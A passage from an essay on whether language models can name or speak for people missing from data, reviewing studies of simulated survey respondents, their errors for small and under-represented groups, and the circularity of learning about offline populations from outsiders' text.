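A model's list can also change each time someone asks. In *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks* (2025), ChatGPT identified on average about seven of the 12 known stakeholders in a space mission, and which ones it found varied. It named the mission's crew only about half the time. Current models may do better, but asking repeatedly is still an easy remedy. If a model names a group in half its answers, five independent requests give a 97% chance of seeing it at least once, though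 repetition can't help with a group the model never names.

### Estimating how many are missing

To estimate how many households are missing from the data, a model needs a figure for the share s that have no phone. The village's 780 phone-owning households then imply a total of 780 ÷ (1 − s). A model that recalls a regional figure of 20% would estimate that 195 households are missing, close to the true 220. A figure of 10% would give 87 and one of 30% would give 334, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the survey that produced the figure.

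Tests of simulated opinion polls suggest that their accuracy depends heavily on whether there is already a published figure. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, which pollsters measure constantly, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites Doudkin's related argument that matching published totals does not show whether a model has simulated individual people or estimated the total directly.

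Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rank eight groups by how badly a survey after a hurricane would under-represent them. They compared its ranking with the actual ranking in an online survey of 946 Florida residents after Hurricane Milton in 2024, using census data for the true shares. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

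Only two of the eight groups were under-represented. The model ranked Hispanic residents second, and they had the largest gap, making up 11% of the sample but 26% of Florida's adults. It ranked people with incomes above $150,000 last, although they had the second-largest gap. Without that group, the correlation would have been about 0.46, so the test is too small to establish how well models identify under-represented groups. The model also relied on research about hurricane surveys in general, while the errors probably came from who joins online panels. The eight groups did not include people without internet access, whom an online survey is likely to miss.

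### Knowing what missing people want

Researchers have put the most effort into the hardest task, getting a model to answer on other people's behalf. They describe a person to a language model, perhaps by age, race and income, and ask it to answer a survey as that person would. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), the idea became popular after Argyle and colleagues showed in 2023 that simulated respondents could reproduce broad patterns in American political surveys. Critics soon found that the simulated respondents misrepresented particular groups.

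The strongest evidence for simulation comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. In the current version of the study, from 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to other questions from a long-running national survey.

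| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With an interview and survey answers, the model closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between its accuracy with demographic details and the consistency of people's own answers. But people missing from the data have given no interview, so a developer has only a description of them, and descriptions barely improved on giving everyone the same answer. A random fifth of each interview was enough for 67.1% accuracy, so even a short conversation was far more useful than a demographic profile. The participants had also agreed to a long interview in English, so they are unlikely to be a good guide to people researchers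 struggle to reach.

An agency may need only a group's average answer, which could be easier to predict than an individual's, but the results for small groups are poor here too. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an earlier test in which simulated answers to common political questions came within four points of the national figures, but were off by 10 points on average for subgroups and by up to 30 for the smallest. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. Small human samples are also imprecise.

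The Pew Research Center, which also surveys real people, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), part of the same research, adds that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

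A low average error can also hide errors about the people most in need. In the Florida study, Wang, Guo and McCarty deleted some answers about preparing for the hurricane and had the model fill them in. Given five other people's answers as examples, the model had an average error of almost exactly zero on a five-point scale. But it guessed 0.41 points too low for people with at least two disadvantages, such as a low income and a disability, and 0.34 points too high for everyone else.

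The model looked more useful when the researchers deleted all the hurricane answers of these disadvantaged people. One version had a typical error of 1.44 points, slightly lower than the 1.50 of the best conventional method. But that version had been given examples from similar people and the average difference between disadvantaged respondents and the rest, both taken from real answers. When the model had only its general training to draw on, its typical error was 1.68.

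### The circularity objection

People who have never been online write almost none of a language model's training text, and many of them also lack bank accounts, phones or medical records. The model may therefore be least reliable about the people for whom an evaluator most needs an outside source. Reward models also do worse on a dialect that is rare in their training data.

Others may still write about these people, but a model may then learn how outsiders see them. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out that online text rarely records who wrote it. When a text mentions blind people, for example, the writer is often sighted. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore imitate what sighted people imagine a blind person would say. Training also rewards the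 most likely wording, which favours a group's typical answer over its range of views.

They tested this with 3,200 people, 16 identities and four models from 2023, including GPT-4. They asked what life in America was like for someone with a given identity, then compared each model's answers with those of people who held that identity and those of outsiders pretending to. Six measures for each of the four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 for non-binary people. One model's answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, opened with an expression of regret that it could not "visually observe the nuances" of the border.

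Nearly every model also gave less varied answers than real people. Making the models' word choices more random turned the answers into nonsense before it made them as varied as people's. Replacing the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a typical name usually brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants, but a difference remained.

On the question about life in America, the models misportrayed White people most consistently, in 23 of 24 comparisons. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that White Americans seldom mention their own race, so other people write much of the text that does. Pew's results were also poor for Republicans, another large and much-discussed group. A large amount of text about a group therefore does not guarantee accuracy. The objection is strongest for groups that are both little discussed and discussed mainly by others, but the study could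 not test the extreme case because it recruited participants online, and, as the researchers note, 37% of the world's people have never used the internet.

### Why naming a gap takes less knowledge

To name rural Togolese women without phones as a group that phone records miss, a language model needs only one outsider's observation that many rural women have no phone. Census officials, surveyors and aid workers routinely record this, and they can be right that the group exists even when they misrepresent its views. The model would need to draw on what these women think before it could speak for them, and few of them have put their views online.

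Wrongly naming a missing group also does less harm than inventing its preferences. An agency may waste some effort checking the name, but it could build a whole programme around invented preferences and see no reason to ask anyone. A student in Fulay and Roy's assembly made a similar distinction, warning that invented people could be a poor substitute for bringing in diverse voices and suggesting that the tool just raise "missing points". Nobody had asked local business owners or university staff whether the tool represented them fairly.

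A language model still cannot name everyone missing from the data. Its training text cannot show which lanes lost their phone signal in last night's storm, or describe a group that no writer has noticed. Familiar generalisations can also mislead. A model asked about Cox's Bazar might well repeat the common view that households without phones are the poorest, which the survey there did not support. An agency that acted on that answer could have moved money away from poorer families.

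Researchers could test directly whether models can name missing people by giving them datasets with a known gap, such as phone records matched to a census, and asking what might be wrong with the data. The prompt should not hint that people are missing. A model that mentions people without phones every time might give a useful reminder, but a checklist could give the same one. Some of the datasets should therefore have no gap, so that such a model doesn't get a perfect score.
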